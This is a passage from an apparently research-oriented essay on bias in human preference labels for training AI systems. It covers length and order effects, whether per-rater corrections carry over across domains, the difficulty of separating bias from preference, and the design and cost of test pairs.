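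Individual biases matter more when a few people supply most of the labels. If one rater provides half of them and 99 others share the rest equally, individual biases contribute 0.30 points, five times as much as with equal shares. Labelling is most likely to be this concentrated in specialised domains with few qualified raters.

The shared bias may also depend on the task. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, 106 people rated responses, half reading text and half listening to audio. Longer responses scored higher in both formats, but the effect was about 40 per cent stronger in text. People also favoured whichever response came second, with no detectable difference between the formats. The same correction for order might therefore work in both formats, but each would need its own correction for length.

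### Correcting by task or by rater

For biases of judgement, most of the evidence favours a separate correction for each task. Overestimation on one task correlated with overestimation on another at about .3 or less in most studies, well below the .5 needed to carry over a full correction. The size of the average bias also varied between tasks. For example, people overestimated their scores on trick questions but not on numeracy questions. Susceptibility to one type of framing did not detectably predict susceptibility to another.

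In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a related characteristic, whether a single set of preferences could explain all of a person's choices. They scored 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain on two years of meat and vegetable purchases and on 22 investment decisions in an experiment. The two scores were uncorrelated. Among 302 other customers, scores on three experimental tasks involving risk, social choices and food were moderately correlated. The supermarket purchases were more random than the experimental choices, so noise may hide part of the relationship. Even so, a developer could not have used the experiment to predict who would shop consistently.

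Scoring habits are the best candidates for rater-specific correction. About half the variance in people's response styles was stable over a year, even though they responded to entirely different statements the second time, and Raj's correction for severity still helped when he tested it on a new conversation. However, these habits mostly affect numerical scores, and studies have tracked examiners' severity only within the same kind of examination.

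A correction for length carries over only partly. Raters in PRISM differed in how much they rewarded longer responses, apparently across conversation types, but the average effect varied with the topic and the length of the prompt. A developer could estimate the average effect for each task and add a small adjustment for each rater.

### A bias or a preference

A rater who chooses long answers in every domain may be swayed by length or may want detail. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that choices alone cannot show which is true. The paper divides behaviour into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward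 function. The rater might therefore want detail and choose well, want nothing in particular and choose long answers by reflex, or want brevity and choose badly every time.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and find that absurd explanations are among the simplest. Reversing both what people want and how they pursue it also produces the same behaviour, with almost no added complexity. Watching the person in more situations doesn't necessarily help, because an explanation can include a different bias for each one. To show how much a full account would have to specify, they ask why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and whether anyone can measure it in a single individual.

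This problem is more fundamental than shared bias. We can tell from raters' labels that one person awards two more points for length than another does, but not whether the difference is bias or taste.

The proof allows planners that nobody would find believable. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about what others want, and infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money, or she may think her opponent has the better hand and want to flatter him by losing. Seeing what she does when she knows his cards would help us tell which, but only if we assume that she acts sensibly on what she wants.

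### Assumptions and experiments that separate them

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well such assumptions hold. They simulated people moving around a grid toward rewards, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. A neural network learned how these people plan and then inferred what they wanted. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all the simulated people.

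| Assumption | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67% |
| People plan well but with random error | 80% |
| Biases unknown, but goals known for some tasks | 90% |
| Biases unknown, but planning close to perfect | 86% |
| Biases unknown, and no starting assumption about planning | 3% |

The last row shows how badly inference can fail when the method does not initially assume that people are roughly competent. With that assumption, or with some known goals, learning the biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But all the learning methods assumed that a person has the same bias across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this assumption very strong, since people may use different rules of thumb in different domains. A developer who relies on many domains to separate bias from preference is therefore assuming that ρ is high.

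Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of a company that asks customers for permission to use their data. Forty per cent agree if they have to opt in, and 65 per cent if they have to opt out. If the default only makes people more likely to choose it, 40 per cent would agree under either policy and 35 per cent would refuse under either. The default therefore doesn't affect the choices of 75 per cent of customers, and 53 per cent of that group (40/75) want to share their data. The company can calculate this from two random groups, each shown one policy. It learns nothing directly about the other 25 per cent, so the proportion of all customers who want to share their data could be anywhere from 40 to 65 per cent.

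The same method would work for the order of two responses, but it treats any choice that stays the same when the order changes as a real preference. A rater swayed by length will choose the longer response in either order, so an experiment on length has to change the length.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove something similar about people who learn from results. If someone tries an option that succeeds half the time but mistakes one in five failures for a success, their choices will look exactly like those of an unbiased person whose option succeeds 60 per cent of the time. An observer can expose confirmation bias by staging a run of failures, because an unbiased person gives up on the option while a biased one discounts the failures and carries on. But staging failures won't expose the bias of someone who overlooks a fixed share of successes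 and sees every failure correctly. The theorems don't cover raters who compare two texts, but they show that an intervention can miss a bias if it changes something the bias doesn't affect.

An effect of length is easier to call a bias when the questions have known answers. In an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer AI explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Assuming people wanted to be accurate, the extra confidence was a mistake. Legal work is harder to test this way because it often has no single right answer. Agreement between lawyers would not show whether an effect of length is a bias either, because, as *JudgmentBench* points out, raters who agree may all be relying on surface cues that are only loosely related to quality.

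### Collecting labels that can tell the difference

A developer could add five kinds of test pairs to ordinary labelling. The costs below assume 400 raters, three domains, one minute per comparison and the $12 an hour that raters received in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They exclude platform fees and the work of writing the pairs.

| Test pair | Number per rater in each domain | What it estimates | Cost |
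|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier pair, repeated in another session | 10 | Random inconsistency | $2,400 |
| An earlier pair in the opposite order | 10 | Pull of position | $2,400 |
| An earlier pair with the prompt reworded | 10 | Pull of wording | $2,400 |
| Same content, with one response padded | 30 | Pull of length itself | $7,200 |
| Same length, with one response more detailed | 30 | Value placed on detail | $7,200 |

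The total is $21,600, and each rater spends four and a half hours on the test pairs.

Swapping the order of two options is an easy way to check for order bias. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI responses in several languages, repeated 10 per cent of comparisons with the options reversed and found that people gave the same verdict more than 90 per cent of the time. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), each person judged 15 pairs in both orders and received an individual bias score. With only 15 pairs, an estimate of a true rate of 20 per cent has a standard error of about 10 points, so such scores are better for estimating a group's bias than one rater's.

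For comparison, the developer also needs to repeat some pairs in the same order. A rater who picks their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time will change their verdict on 32 per cent of repeated pairs even if order has no effect. Only changes beyond that rate, or changes that consistently favour one position, are evidence of a bias. The developer should also separate the two versions of each pair in time and randomise which comes first.

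The two sets of length pairs address the identification problem. A rater who wants detail but doesn't care about length will split evenly on the padded pairs and choose the more detailed response when the lengths match. A rater who is swayed only by length will choose the padded responses and split evenly when the lengths match. The developer still has to assume that padding has no value, which would be wrong for a reader who finds fuller wording easier to follow.

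Designed pairs are also much more informative than ordinary labels. If raters' reactions to length vary as in the averaging example, 30 padded pairs give a reliability of about .7, provided the two responses in each pair are equally good. Reaching the same reliability would take about 150 PRISM conversations, because their responses differ in many ways besides length.

Having each rater label items in several domains does not by itself increase the number of labels, and it is the only way to estimate ρ. A precise estimate also requires many raters. If ρ is .3 and both scores have a reliability of .7, 100 raters would give a 95 per cent confidence interval for ρ from about .02 to .56. With 400 raters, the interval would narrow to about .16 to .43, which excludes .5.

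Raters who can judge all the domains are hard to find. Few know both medicine and programming, and experts are expensive. *JudgmentBench* values the lawyers' time at about $48,500 for 3,069 judgements, or $16 each, though comparisons took less than half as long as scoring against a list of criteria. At $16 per comparison, the full design would cost about $1.7 million. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest limiting the cost by using small sets of repeated items, but don't settle how many are enough. A small set can reveal how inconsistent raters are, but it can't show whether an individual's bias carries over to another domain.

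### Correcting a bias without overriding disagreement

Correcting raters could discount the preferences of people who want something different. In PRISM, raters' written requests for shorter or longer answers were related to the weight they gave length, so at least part of the difference between raters reflects what they say they want. Subtracting each rater's preference for length would remove this stated preference along with any bias.

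Dropping inconsistent raters causes a similar problem. Goldin and Reck analysed enrolment in a company pension plan and found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to enrol. Counting only the employees who would make the same choice under either default would have understated support for the plan.

Leaving the labels uncorrected can also distort the feedback, because a rater who is swayed by padding is then counted as preferring it. A developer can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand which features should not matter, such as the order of the responses or words that add nothing, and asking raters whether they agree. Differences over detail, tone or what counts as harmful should stay in the data unless there is separate evidence of error. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend personalisation when raters hold different values, and better instructions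 when they understand a word such as "helpful" differently.

Even correcting for a rater's severity can remove an opinion. In harm ratings, for example, a strict rater may sincerely believe that harm begins at a lower level than other raters think.

The objection is strongest when a correction comes from another domain. If ρ is .3 and R is .5, more than 95 per cent of the variance in the corrections is unrelated to raters' biases in the new domain. A developer who applied the corrections in full would mostly add noise to judgements that may have been sound.
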